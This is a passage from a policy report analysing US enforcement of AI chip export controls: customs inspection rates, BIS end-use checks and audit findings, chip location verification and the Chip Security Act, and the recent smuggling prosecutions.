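These figures are not inspection rates, mainly because they leave out inspections that found nothing wrong. If officers physically examined 1% of filed shipments, or about 168,000, and 705 of those examinations led to a detention, they would have found a reason to hold the goods about once in 240 examinations. If they examined only 0.1%, or about 16,800, the same 705 detentions would mean they found a reason about once in 24. BIS's figures are equally consistent with both inspection rates.

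The detention and seizure counts also come from BIS, which lists them among its own preventive enforcement actions. CBP makes seizures under many other laws and refers most export seizures to ICE, so BIS's total may omit some seizures of controlled goods. The filings cover exports of every kind, while the detentions and seizures cover all the goods that BIS controls. BIS gives no separate figure for chips.

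The ratio of seizures to detentions is not the share of held shipments that turned out to be illegal, even though it comes to a third. An officer who already has probable cause can seize goods without a long detention first, and a shipment held in September may not be seized until the next fiscal year. Adding the two numbers could count the same shipment twice.

Staffing gives a better idea of how high the rate of physical examination could be. If all 658 outbound officers from FY2010 worked only on cargo, 220 days a year, and each opened two shipments a day, they would examine about 290,000 shipments a year, or 1.7% of today's filings. At that pace, opening one filed shipment in ten would take about 3,800 officers. The workload is an assumption, and a team with an X-ray machine could examine far more shipments, but CBP would need a much larger outbound force to open a large share of American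 exports.

### What an officer can tell from a sealed server

X-rays work best when the hidden goods look different from the declared ones. Harithas reports that in June 2023, Hong Kong customs officers scanned 15 containers that supposedly held wood pulp and saw suspicious shapes. Each container had boxes of pulp on top and chips underneath. Some machines can distinguish organic from inorganic material, so they may also pick out a chip in a bag of rice.

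A chip inside a server is much harder to spot because servers normally contain circuit boards, so a scan that shows them looks ordinary. Harithas judges that scanners would probably miss AI hardware hidden inside an ordinary workstation or commercial server, and that most officers without special training would miss it too. The machine's weight could reveal the hardware, as could unusual heat or noise when it is switched on. Checking for these signs takes time and some knowledge of the product, both of which are scarce in a busy cargo shed.

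If the officer opens the case, he can compare the model numbers and quantities with the filing. This could expose an exporter who has declared eight chips and packed eighty, or the kind of mislabelling that prosecutors describe in Operation Gatekeeper. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that Operation Gatekeeper involved at least $160 million of AI chips.

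The officer cannot determine who will use the hardware by examining it. The fifty servers ordered by the false buyer in Malaysia would pass inspection, since a server bound for Shenzhen looks the same as one that will stay in Johor. He could catch the diversion only if he had information about the buyer from another source, such as an informant, a BIS analyst or a report on an earlier visit to its premises.

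Better examinations would therefore be more effective against false labels than against false buyers. Smugglers could respond by putting less effort into disguising the hardware and more into setting up a convincing company abroad. That would still raise their costs and leave a paper trail that investigators can follow later.

### Chips that never pass a US port

Many chips never enter the United States, so the quality of American inspections does not affect them. A factory in Taiwan can make an advanced chip, a second company can install it in a server there, and an airline can fly the server directly to Malaysia. US law may still require a licence for the sale, but CBP has no officer at Taipei's airport with the power to open the crate, and there is no American export filing for its software to score.

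CBP also misses resales abroad, such as the second leg from Malaysia to China in the earlier example. C4ADS (2026), an investigative research group, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026, including by transshipment through Southeast Asia.

Goods in transit through the United States are an exception because CBP can physically inspect them. The eCFR's *Subpart A—General Requirements* defines these as goods that cross the country from one foreign place to another without entering the American market. A smuggler who can choose another route has no reason to send goods through the United States.

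Foreign authorities sometimes intercept shipments that US customs does not. *Nvidia Chip Smuggling and the Taiwan-China Semiconductor Crackdown* (Wondrasek, 2026) reports that prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung raided nine sites in June 2026 and seized about fifty servers before they could leave. The source is a technology company's blog, so the details may be unreliable. If the account is right, one foreign operation stopped about as many servers as the Malaysian firm in the example ordered, and none of them would appear in American port statistics.

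The United States cannot count on help from foreign customs agencies everywhere. Harithas points out that these agencies have their own priorities, that many cannot afford advanced scanners, and that few see enough export-control cases to become good at them. Even Germany, the largest exporter in the European Union, handles fewer than a hundred criminal export-control proceedings a year. The Netherlands has dealt with the shortage of experience by giving the work to a specialist customs team that can enter companies' premises and demand records. Harithas suggests similar regional units, each with two to four American experts working beside officers from local customs agencies.

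Even an accurate inspection rate for American ports would therefore overstate how much of the trade anyone checks. If 40% of restricted chips passed through the United States and CBP opened every crate, the other 60% would still travel without an American inspection. No public source gives the actual share that passes through the United States.

### Does a low rate matter if the targeting is good?

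Customs officers have good reason not to inspect at random, because nearly all of the 16.8 million annual filings have nothing to do with chips. The median estimate from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, is that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Packed as tightly as Harithas describes, they would fit in about 230 small freight boxes. Officers who opened one box in a thousand at random would most likely miss all of them. They could stop the whole trade with very few inspections if they knew which boxes to open.

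The share of smuggled chips that CBP stops depends on what share pass through a US port, what share of those it picks out before departure, and how often an examination then reveals the violation. If each of these were one half, CBP would stop one in eight smuggled chips. The overall inspection rate is not one of these factors, and doubling the number of random inspections would hardly change the result. Better information about buyers could improve it a great deal.

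A low inspection rate is not in itself a failure, but there is little public evidence that CBP targets its inspections well. The scoring software depends on what the exporter has declared, and a careful smuggler will declare a routine product, a plausible price and a buyer with a clean record. In 2007 the inspector general found that CBP's targeting was inconsistent and that the agency had no measures of its results. In 2012 GAO found that investigators and intelligence agencies had no formal way of pooling their data to identify trends in illegal transshipment. CBP may have fixed these problems since then, but it has not shown publicly that it has.

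Companies that join CBP's Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism accept extra security requirements and can receive fewer cargo inspections in return. GAO (2026) reported that about 4% of participants (480 companies) had been involved in at least one security incident, such as a shipment containing drugs. This is a share of companies, not shipments, and without a figure for companies outside the programme, it cannot show whether CBP trusts the wrong ones, though it does show that trusted companies can still be involved in incidents. Harithas warns that smugglers can exploit a respected shipper's reputation by hiding goods in its cargo without its knowledge.

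Some random inspections would be useful here, even though they would catch few smugglers. If officers open only high-risk shipments, they learn how often a high score is right but not what they are missing among low-scoring shipments. Suppose CBP examined 3,000 randomly chosen shipments of ordinary servers and found no hidden AI chips. It could then be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand such shipments contained any that its examinations could detect. CBP would learn more about its targeting this way than from another year of seizure totals. The inspections would take one officer almost seven years at two a day, or a team of twenty about four months.

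Better data would help too. The Census Bureau says CBP is working to receive cargo lists directly from carriers before departure, starting with a proposed rule for railways. In rail and sea trials, carriers' information about routes and dates was more accurate than exporters' estimates. Harithas would go further and allow only approved logistics companies to carry advanced chips, using digital waybills with a unique identifier for each consignment. Each month, the companies would report any delivery that had not arrived within two to four weeks. He accepts that smugglers would try to forge the waybills. The scheme would also do little about a false buyer who takes delivery on time.

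Investigators may already have a more direct method. In August, SiliconANGLE (2025) described unconfirmed reports that US officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips. Dell said it was unaware of any such programme, and Nvidia said it did not put secret trackers in its products. A tracker could show that a server had left Malaysia for China, which an examination at an American airport cannot. But officials would first have to suspect the shipment and reach it before it left.

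## Checks on buyers abroad

Once a server has left the United States, BIS relies mainly on end-use checks to find out whether the buyer is genuine and still has the server. In 2024 a BIS official told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that about a quarter of checks do not end in a favourable grade. BIS can visit only a tiny share of buyers, so the value of the checks depends heavily on which buyers it picks and what it does with the results.

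### From shipping record to grade

Export compliance specialists in the Office of Enforcement Analysis choose which sales to check. Each year BIS gives them a targeting strategy that gives priority to emerging technologies, regions of concern and goods with military uses. They search shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations, then submit their choices for approval. They can pick sales that needed no licence as well as licensed ones.

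The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers the controls on Russia and Belarus, describes the rest of the procedure. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and asks the exporter for documents such as the invoice and the licence. An officer arranges the visit with the US embassy and the host government, goes to the site, collects evidence and recommends a grade. A supervisor makes the final decision.

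| Grade | What the officer found | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods as the licence and the regulations allow | Nothing more |
| Unfavourable | Signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorised use | Add the parties to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not finish the check, for example because he could not find the company or it refused him access | Add the parties to the watch list and consider them for the public Unverified List |

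The watch list flags a party's later licence applications for closer review. BIS does not have enough staff to review every application this closely. The Unverified List names companies that BIS could not confirm are genuine, as a warning to exporters. The grade behind a listing is ambiguous, because an honest firm that has moved and a shell company that never had an office can both receive it.

An unfavourable check can also lead BIS to refuse a licence or put the buyer on the Entity List. BIS sends agents to the American exporter too, to find out what it knew. If the exporter broke the rules unwittingly, the agents explain the problem and tell it to be more careful, which makes it harder for the exporter to claim ignorance if it breaks them again.

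### How far 1,840 checks go

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in FY2025. Only 54 took place before shipment, to test whether a buyer was reliable, and the other 1,786 took place afterwards. BIS made roughly one pre-shipment check for every 565 licence applications it processed in 2025. The Malaysian firm in the earlier example would probably get its licence without a visit.

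Officers living abroad did about 88% of the checks in FY2025, or roughly 1,620. BIS told the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General that it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in FY2022 and FY2023. The Senate subcommittee says the analyst was in Canada. Other counts give 12 officers, possibly because they include the analyst. If there were 11 officers in FY2025, each averaged about 147 checks, or three a working week. They also had to arrange the visits, travel around their regions and write reports.

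Other staff, including Sentinel teams, did the remaining 220 or so checks. A Sentinel team is a pair of US-based agents who visit countries that no resident officer covers. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a team usually completes 25 to 30 checks in a week. At that rate, one team could do all 220 in seven to nine weeks of travel. With five or six visits a day, a team can confirm that a company exists and has a particular machine, but it has little time to account for thousands of chips in a data centre.

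In 2024 the Sentinel programme had no budget line of its own, so BIS paid for trips out of other funds. As a result, BIS could check companies in countries without a nearby officer only every two to three years.

Trade can change a lot between checks, as it did in Armenia and Georgia. Four large American chipmakers nearly doubled their combined exports to the two countries from 2021 to 2022, and by 2023 their exports to Armenia were almost 12 times the 2021 level. Public reporting had already linked companies there to Russian efforts to buy American chips. Over FY2022 and FY2023, BIS made five Russia-related checks in Armenia and none in Georgia, out of 1,304 worldwide. The trade figures don't prove that the extra chips went to Russia, but they were a clear reason to check buyers in both countries.

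BIS has not published the share of its checks that involved chips. Many of the Russia-related checks probably did, since Russia's weapons makers want ordinary electronics. The number of those checks is a poor guide to how often BIS inspects the advanced AI chips that China wants.

### What happens after a bad result

The Commerce inspector general covered the same two years as the Senate, but examined only 676 checks that BIS's case system identified as mainly about Russia or Belarus. BIS graded 544 of them favourable (80%), 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). In its reply to the auditors, BIS argued that a failure rate of almost 20% showed the checks were effective.

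The rate shows that specialists can find suspicious buyers, but without random checks for comparison, no one can tell how many they miss. Most of the bad results were unverified, meaning that officers had not established whether there was a violation.

Eight specialists selected the checks, and their choice of targets depended partly on chance. When auditors asked the specialists how they worked, most did not mention BIS's targeting guidelines, and one did not know them. One specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None had done a risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets, because BIS's software could not combine data from different sources or flag suspicious patterns.

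The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General also found that staff often failed to act on what officers had learned. They had opened no investigative lead for 7 of the 38 unfavourable checks. BIS said it should take only days to add a party to the watch list, but for the 94 unverified checks the record was:

| Time taken to add the party to the watch list | Checks |
|---|---|
| Timely | 26 |
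| 60 to 180 days | 20 |
| 180 to 365 days | 10 |
| More than a year | 23 |
| Not added | 15 |

Staff added 19 of these parties only after the auditors asked about them. Only eight of the 94 checks led to a listing on the Unverified List, and specialists admitted they should have nominated parties from 19 others. In one case, a supposed buyer in Hong Kong did not answer BIS and had no premises there. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody did. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

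Such lapses waste an officer's visit. If the Malaysian firm refused to let an officer in and nobody put it on the watch list, nothing would flag its next licence application.

Records were often incomplete as well. Auditors reviewed 157 checks in detail and found that 111 lacked supporting documents in the case system. For seven, specialists could not find any documents, not even the officer's own report. The sample contained all 132 unfavourable results and only 25 favourable ones, so the problem may be less common among checks in general, but investigators are most likely to need the evidence from checks that went badly.

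The inspector general had found similar faults in 2020. This time BIS accepted four of the six recommendations and said that work on better software was under way, subject to funding. It refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying that an arbitrary number would encourage officers to rush. That is a reasonable worry about quotas, since each officer already does about three checks a week. But the auditors had asked for an estimate of need, and they pointed out that BIS already sets annual targets for checks.

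### Getting access, especially in China

An American officer needs permission from both the buyer and the host government to inspect the buyer's premises abroad. The government can therefore block a check by refusing permission or by delaying the visit long enough for the goods to disappear.

Delays in China led BIS to adopt a two-step policy in October 2022. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin adding the company to the Unverified List. If the obstruction then lasts another 60 days, BIS can move towards adding the company to the Entity List. The threat gives Chinese companies a reason to press their government to allow the check. But the policy can also punish an honest company for its government's decision, and it gives a dishonest company months to move the goods before it faces the heavier penalty.

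The number of approved checks rose after the policy began. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 62 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in FY2022, 238 in FY2023 and 174 in FY2024. The policy may not explain the whole increase, because China also lifted its Covid restrictions during FY2023 and BIS was looking harder for goods that reached Russia through Hong Kong. The figures combine Hong Kong with the mainland, so they don't show how many visits Beijing allowed.

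The 174 checks in FY2024 amount to about one for every 10,300 exports to China and Hong Kong. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports are outside its control or pose little security risk. The objection is reasonable, since goods such as soybeans need no end-use check. The share of controlled exports that BIS checks would be more useful, but BIS has not published it.

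BIS itself caused some of the gaps in China. Of the 642 checks it approved there from FY2020 to FY2024, 99 were still open when auditors reviewed them, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Managers did not know until the auditors told them. The case system cannot send reminders, so supervisors had to open each record to see whether there had been any progress.

The public version of the audit redacts the types of goods involved in the 23 missed checks. The goods were worth $1.75 million in total, about the price of six servers at the $300,000 each assumed in the earlier example, so none of the missed checks can have involved a large order for a data centre.

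Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but specialists had not submitted the results for closure on time. Half of these files had been open for more than a year. Meanwhile, 13 Chinese parties with bad results were missing from the watch list. The auditors concluded that BIS had not taken adequate action. BIS disputed this, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, but accepted both recommendations for closer supervision.

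Language may be another obstacle, since an officer who doesn't know Chinese depends on someone else to explain a Chinese company's records and answers. The Senate subcommittee cited a former BIS official who told House staff that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin during the official's time there.

### Servers that move after the visit

A favourable grade applies only to the day of the visit. If a Malaysian firm sends its fifty servers to China after three months, an officer who comes in the sixth month will find empty racks, which is useful evidence but too late to stop the transfer.

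A dishonest buyer with advance notice can also delay a shipment until the officer has left, or fill the racks with borrowed or dummy machines. Prosecutors allege such substitutions in some smuggling cases. An officer with a list of serial numbers and enough time to check each machine could detect them. Even inspecting the actual servers may not resolve suspicions about a buyer. Those about the cloud company Megaspeed continued after BIS officials visited it in June 2025.

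Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, like nuclear inspections. This would make it harder to stage a site for inspectors. Host governments would have to give up some control over visits, which Malaysia might accept more readily than China. BIS would also need enough officers to revisit sites, and its officers already struggle to reach new ones.

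Manufacturers can do some of the checking. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia carries out its own post-shipment checks at customers' sites. Customers who want to buy more chips have good reason to let their supplier in. But the supplier also wants to keep selling to them, so its checks are no substitute for an independent inspection.

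### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Software could check a chip's location every day instead of once every few years. The usual proposal is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. A computer at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its reply with a secret cryptographic key so that another machine cannot answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. They have to go there and back, so:

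maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If the checking computer is in Singapore, a reply within 3 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 300 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre across the border in Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply over fibre from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor, they would need to copy its key or tamper with the software that handles the reply.

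A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one. A busy network or an indirect cable route could delay a message from Johor by 30 milliseconds, and the result would then be consistent with either city. Repeating the test helps, because the fastest reply sets the limit on how far away the chip can be. Running the test from computers in several places also helps.

Nvidia already offers a tool of this general kind, called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says a small program on the server sends information to a cloud service, which also uses cryptography to confirm that the graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, are intact. The tool estimates a GPU's location from the delay between it and Nvidia's servers. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, this estimate is about as accurate as looking up the location of an internet address. That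 should usually be enough to tell whether a GPU is in Malaysia or China, but it may not show which building it is in.

The tool was optional when Nvidia launched it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use it. The tool can help BIS during inspections, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has announced no penalty for companies that don't comply.

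Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the about 140,000 AI chips that CNAS estimates smugglers took to China in 2024 alone. Many owners of the covered GPUs signed up voluntarily, so they are probably not the customers most likely to smuggle.

A smuggler can also switch the program off or disconnect the server. The chip then stops replying, but this is suspicious only if someone expected a reply. Nvidia would need to know which chips went to which customer, which is harder when distributors and server makers resell them.

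The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, concedes that software alone is easier to fool than tamper-proof circuits built into the chip. But those circuits would probably need considerable research and would not help with chips already in use. The foundation argues that software can still deter smuggling, especially at large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips at once.

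### The Chip Security Act and false alarms

Congress is close to requiring some form of verification. The original bill (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By then the bill gave Commerce a year and let it choose from several methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site.

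The chip industry had opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision a few weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least the software version of tracking is practical.

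On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, this was the last approval the Act needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one when Eastland wrote on 4 December. The Act would require exported AI chips to have either location tracking or a way to monitor inventory. If Commerce accepts inventory checks alone, the law might add little to the visits that already take place.

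Opponents worry about privacy and security as well as feasibility. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. But the passage it quotes says only that the Act does not require such features.

False alarms from location tracking are a more practical concern. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that honest companies would have to spend time and money on unproven systems and report false positives, while experienced smugglers kept using resellers and shell companies. A network fault, a repair or a lawful move to another building could make an honest buyer's chips look suspicious.

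Supporters' published replies mostly address deliberate deception rather than innocent errors. The Foundation for American Innovation stresses how hard it would be to fake a whole data centre. In a March 2026 letter, the Office of Sen. Tom Cotton accepts that "no tool is foolproof" but argues that smugglers' concealment methods call for newer solutions. Neither reply addresses how an error would affect an honest company.

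The workload depends largely on what counts as an alarm. If 100,000 chips report daily and one reading in a thousand is wrong, companies would have to explain 36,500 false alarms a year, about 20 times the number of end-use checks BIS now completes. There would be far fewer if the system raised an alarm only when many of a site's chips stop reporting or appear to be far away for several days. For example, if 20 of 1,000 sites had diverted their servers, a system that caught 90% of those sites and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would produce 67 alarms, 18 of them genuine.

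On those assumptions, about 27% of alarms would be correct, close to the share of today's checks that have unfavorable results. At the current pace, one officer could visit all 67 sites in less than half a year. This answers the objection better than the replies about spoofing do, as long as an alarm leads to a question or a visit rather than an automatic penalty. Officers would still need permission to enter and would have to arrive before the servers were in China.

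## How many chip cases have been prosecuted

Federal prosecutors charged 17 defendants in semiconductor smuggling cases between January 2025 and mid-November 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The statement links the defendants to six separate investigations but names none of the cases. Four of the defendants appear to have pleaded guilty, and only one prison sentence is known. BIS publishes much larger totals, such as 65 convictions for FY2025, but more than half of those convictions were in cases about guns or aircraft.

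### What each number counts

Officials can count criminal cases at any of several stages. An investigation may last years and cover one person or a dozen. With enough evidence, prosecutors can file a complaint, a sworn statement that lets a judge authorise an arrest. To take a serious charge to trial, they normally need an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the evidence in private. A conviction follows a guilty plea or a guilty verdict at trial, and the judge usually sentences the defendant months later.

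The number of prosecutions depends on whether you count cases, defendants or charges. In a Florida case from November 2025, a single indictment named four people, and the charges against them add up to 38.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported 162 indictments in calendar year 2025, up from 112 in 2024, under the heading "Indictments and Arrests". It doesn't explain whether an indictment of four people counts once or four times, or how it counts someone arrested on a complaint. It also doesn't break the figures down by product.

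The 65 convictions cover a different twelve months, from October 2024 to September 2025. BIS lists them by sentencing date, so the figure counts sentencings, and chip cases appear later as a result. On 10 October 2025, ten days after the fiscal year ended, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty to smuggling AI chips. The FY2026 table is the earliest that could include his case. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker who pleaded guilty in October 2026, faces sentencing in September 2027, so his conviction will probably first appear in a report on FY2027.

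News reports also confuse the stages of a prosecution. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* described charges in March 2026 as indictments, but prosecutors had announced only complaints.

### Sixty-five convictions, none for AI chips

Appendix B of BIS's annual report names 63 of the 65 convicted defendants and lists the other two sentencings as sealed. One can find the chip cases by counting each named defendant once and sorting the defendants by the goods in the "Case Details" column. If the goods fit two groups, the charges determine which one to use. For example, Christopher Hagan's case involved sending night-vision devices and rifle optics to China, but he was convicted of conspiracies involving stolen property, so he belongs with the thefts of government equipment.

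| Goods or conduct | Named defendants | Share of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms, gun parts and ammunition | 28 | 44% |
| Aircraft, helicopters and their parts | 8 | 13% |
| Stolen US government equipment | 7 | 11% |
| Electronic test equipment for Russia | 3 | 5% |
| Semiconductor technology for China | 2 | 3% |
| Electronic components for Russia | 2 | 3% |
| AI chips | 0 | 0% |
| Everything else | 13 | 21% |

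The two defendants in the China group are Lin Chen, who tried to supply chip-making equipment to a company on the Entity List, and Cadence Design Systems, an American company that sells chip design tools. Neither case was about finished chips. In the Russian cases, Nikolay Goltsev received 40 months in prison over components for drones and guided missiles, and Nikolay Grigorev received four years' probation over electronic components. The table doesn't show whether those components were chips, though many may have been.

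A few other defendants could arguably be counted. David Bohmerwald sent accelerometers, which are motion sensors, to Hong Kong. Adding him and the three test-equipment defendants to the four above gives eight people, or 13% of the named total. That is about the most that a generous definition of a semiconductor case would include, and none of the eight defendants' cases involved AI chips. The two sealed cases could add at most two more.

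BIS says its FY2025 convictions led to 2,668 months of imprisonment. Cases about semiconductor technology for China account for four of those months, all from Chen's sentence.

BIS says the 65 convictions were for "export violations", but only 11 of the 63 named defendants have a conviction under the Export Control Reform Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, an older law that prosecutors also use against illegal exports. A general conspiracy charge can also rest on an export violation, as Cadence's did. But the table also includes a man convicted of conspiring to distribute heroin and fentanyl, in a case about drones for smugglers in Mexico, and a company convicted over unregistered pesticides. BIS seems to include any conviction in a case its agents worked on. The count is therefore a poor measure of how often anyone is punished for breaking the chip controls, though it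 is a fair record of the agents' work.

### Seventeen defendants in six investigations

The departments published their tally of 17 defendants while defending their handling of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company against which they had announced no charges. They gave no list, but the public charges fit the total:

| Case and number of defendants | Charged | Chips or value alleged | Route to China | How it came to light | Status in early December 2026 |
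|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions (2) | August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars of chips, including H100s | Singapore and Malaysia | First lead not public; agents searched the office and phones | One defendant probably pleaded guilty and received a year and a day; the other's outcome unconfirmed |
| Operation Gatekeeper (4) | By October 2025 (2); November and December 2025 (2) | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | US warehouses, then China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | First lead not public; officials detained some equipment | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; later outcomes unconfirmed |
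| Florida case (4) | November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; two later shipments stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | First lead not public; agents stopped the last two shipments | Later pleas or verdicts unconfirmed |
| Super Micro case (3) | March 2026 | About $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | First lead not public; Commerce inspected the stored goods | One guilty plea, one not guilty plea, one fugitive |
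| Zheng, Kelly and English (3) | March 2026 | 750 servers ordered for about $170 million; none supplied | Thailand (planned) | First lead not public; the supplier and chip maker had questioned the order | Later pleas or verdicts unconfirmed |
| Greg Lui (1) | September 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | First lead not public; the indictment cites emails and bank records | Arrested 1 October; later plea unconfirmed |

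The sixth case is almost certainly that of Greg Lui. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest about six weeks before the tally appeared. The other five cases have 16 defendants in all, and Lui brings the total to 17.

The six cases reach that total only if Hao Global, the Houston company that Hsu owns, is counted. This is a natural reading, since a company can be a defendant and BIS includes companies in its own conviction figures. If officials counted only people, the six cases include only 16, and the departments must have counted someone else. Other semiconductor cases fit less well, because prosecutors charged Lin Chen before 2025 and Cadence's case involved design technology rather than smuggled chips.

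### Resellers in California and Florida

The earliest of the alleged schemes began in October 2022, the same month as the main chip controls. According to the complaint, as Freifeld reported for Reuters, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of ALX Solutions, a company near Los Angeles, exported Nvidia H100s and other technology to China without licences until July 2025. They had founded the company shortly after the controls came in.

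The Justice Department described at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia, and payments from China and Hong Kong. Agents searched the company's office and seized the two defendants' phones, which held messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US law.

Clough (2026) reported in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* that a Chinese national pleaded guilty to conspiracy in Los Angeles on 16 January 2026. The court, the charge and the value of the chips match the ALX case, so the defendant was probably Geng or Yang. Clough (2026) reported in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* that a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national, probably the same person, to a year and a day on 12 June.

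The Florida defendants allegedly worked on a smaller scale. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. Prosecutors allege that Ho and Li used a front company in Tampa to buy the chips and that Raymond supplied them through his electronics business in Alabama. The four allegedly sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025 and received more than $3.89 million from China to pay for the scheme.

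Law enforcement then stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. According to the indictment, none of the four defendants applied for a licence. The Florida case is unusual among the six because prosecutors say how many chips reached China and describe shipments that agents stopped.

Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, allegedly ran a far larger scheme. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly gave manufacturers false papers showing buyers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports didn't need a licence at the time, and then had freight companies send the servers to China. Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia from January to October 2024.

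According to the indictment, Lui ordered 27 servers in January 2024 for about $7.6 million, or roughly $282,000 each. The servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and an alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone on to China. At that price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers, but the models probably varied.

Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* lists maximum sentences of 20 years for conspiring to break the export controls, 20 years for conspiring to launder money and 10 years for smuggling. Lui and the other defendants who have not pleaded guilty are presumed innocent.

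### Operation Gatekeeper

KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) called the prosecution that came out of Operation Gatekeeper a "purported first-of-its-kind case". Hsu and Hao Global admitted smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the purchases.

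The $160 million includes attempted exports, so it does not measure how much reached China. The department also said it had seized more than $50 million, described in its headline as advanced chips and in its text as "Nvidia technologies and cash". Without a breakdown, readers cannot subtract the value of the seized chips from the total.

Prosecutors charged two more men when they made the case public. Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company, and Fanyue Gong owned a technology company in New York. The complaint against Gong alleges that his workers relabelled chips in American warehouses before export. Yuan allegedly helped organise inspections of the goods for a Hong Kong logistics company and discussed giving officials a false story so that they would release detained equipment.

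Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison because prosecutors charged him with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. Gong faces up to 10 years for conspiring to smuggle. Hsu also faces up to 10 years, and the court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

On the day of the announcement in December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). The change did not make Hsu's exports legal, since he had no licence. But a defence lawyer could reasonably ask a judge how much harm there was in smuggling a chip the government was now willing to license.

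### The Super Micro case

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a California manufacturer. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names the defendants but not the company. Yih-Shyan Liaw was Super Micro's co-founder and a board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker. BIS's annual report calls them "three Super Micro executives", which is wrong about Sun.

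According to the indictment, the defendants arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Many were assembled in the United States and shipped through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan. The Southeast Asian company then had them repackaged and sent to China. The defendants also allegedly gave false documents to Super Micro's compliance staff, who had to approve the sales.

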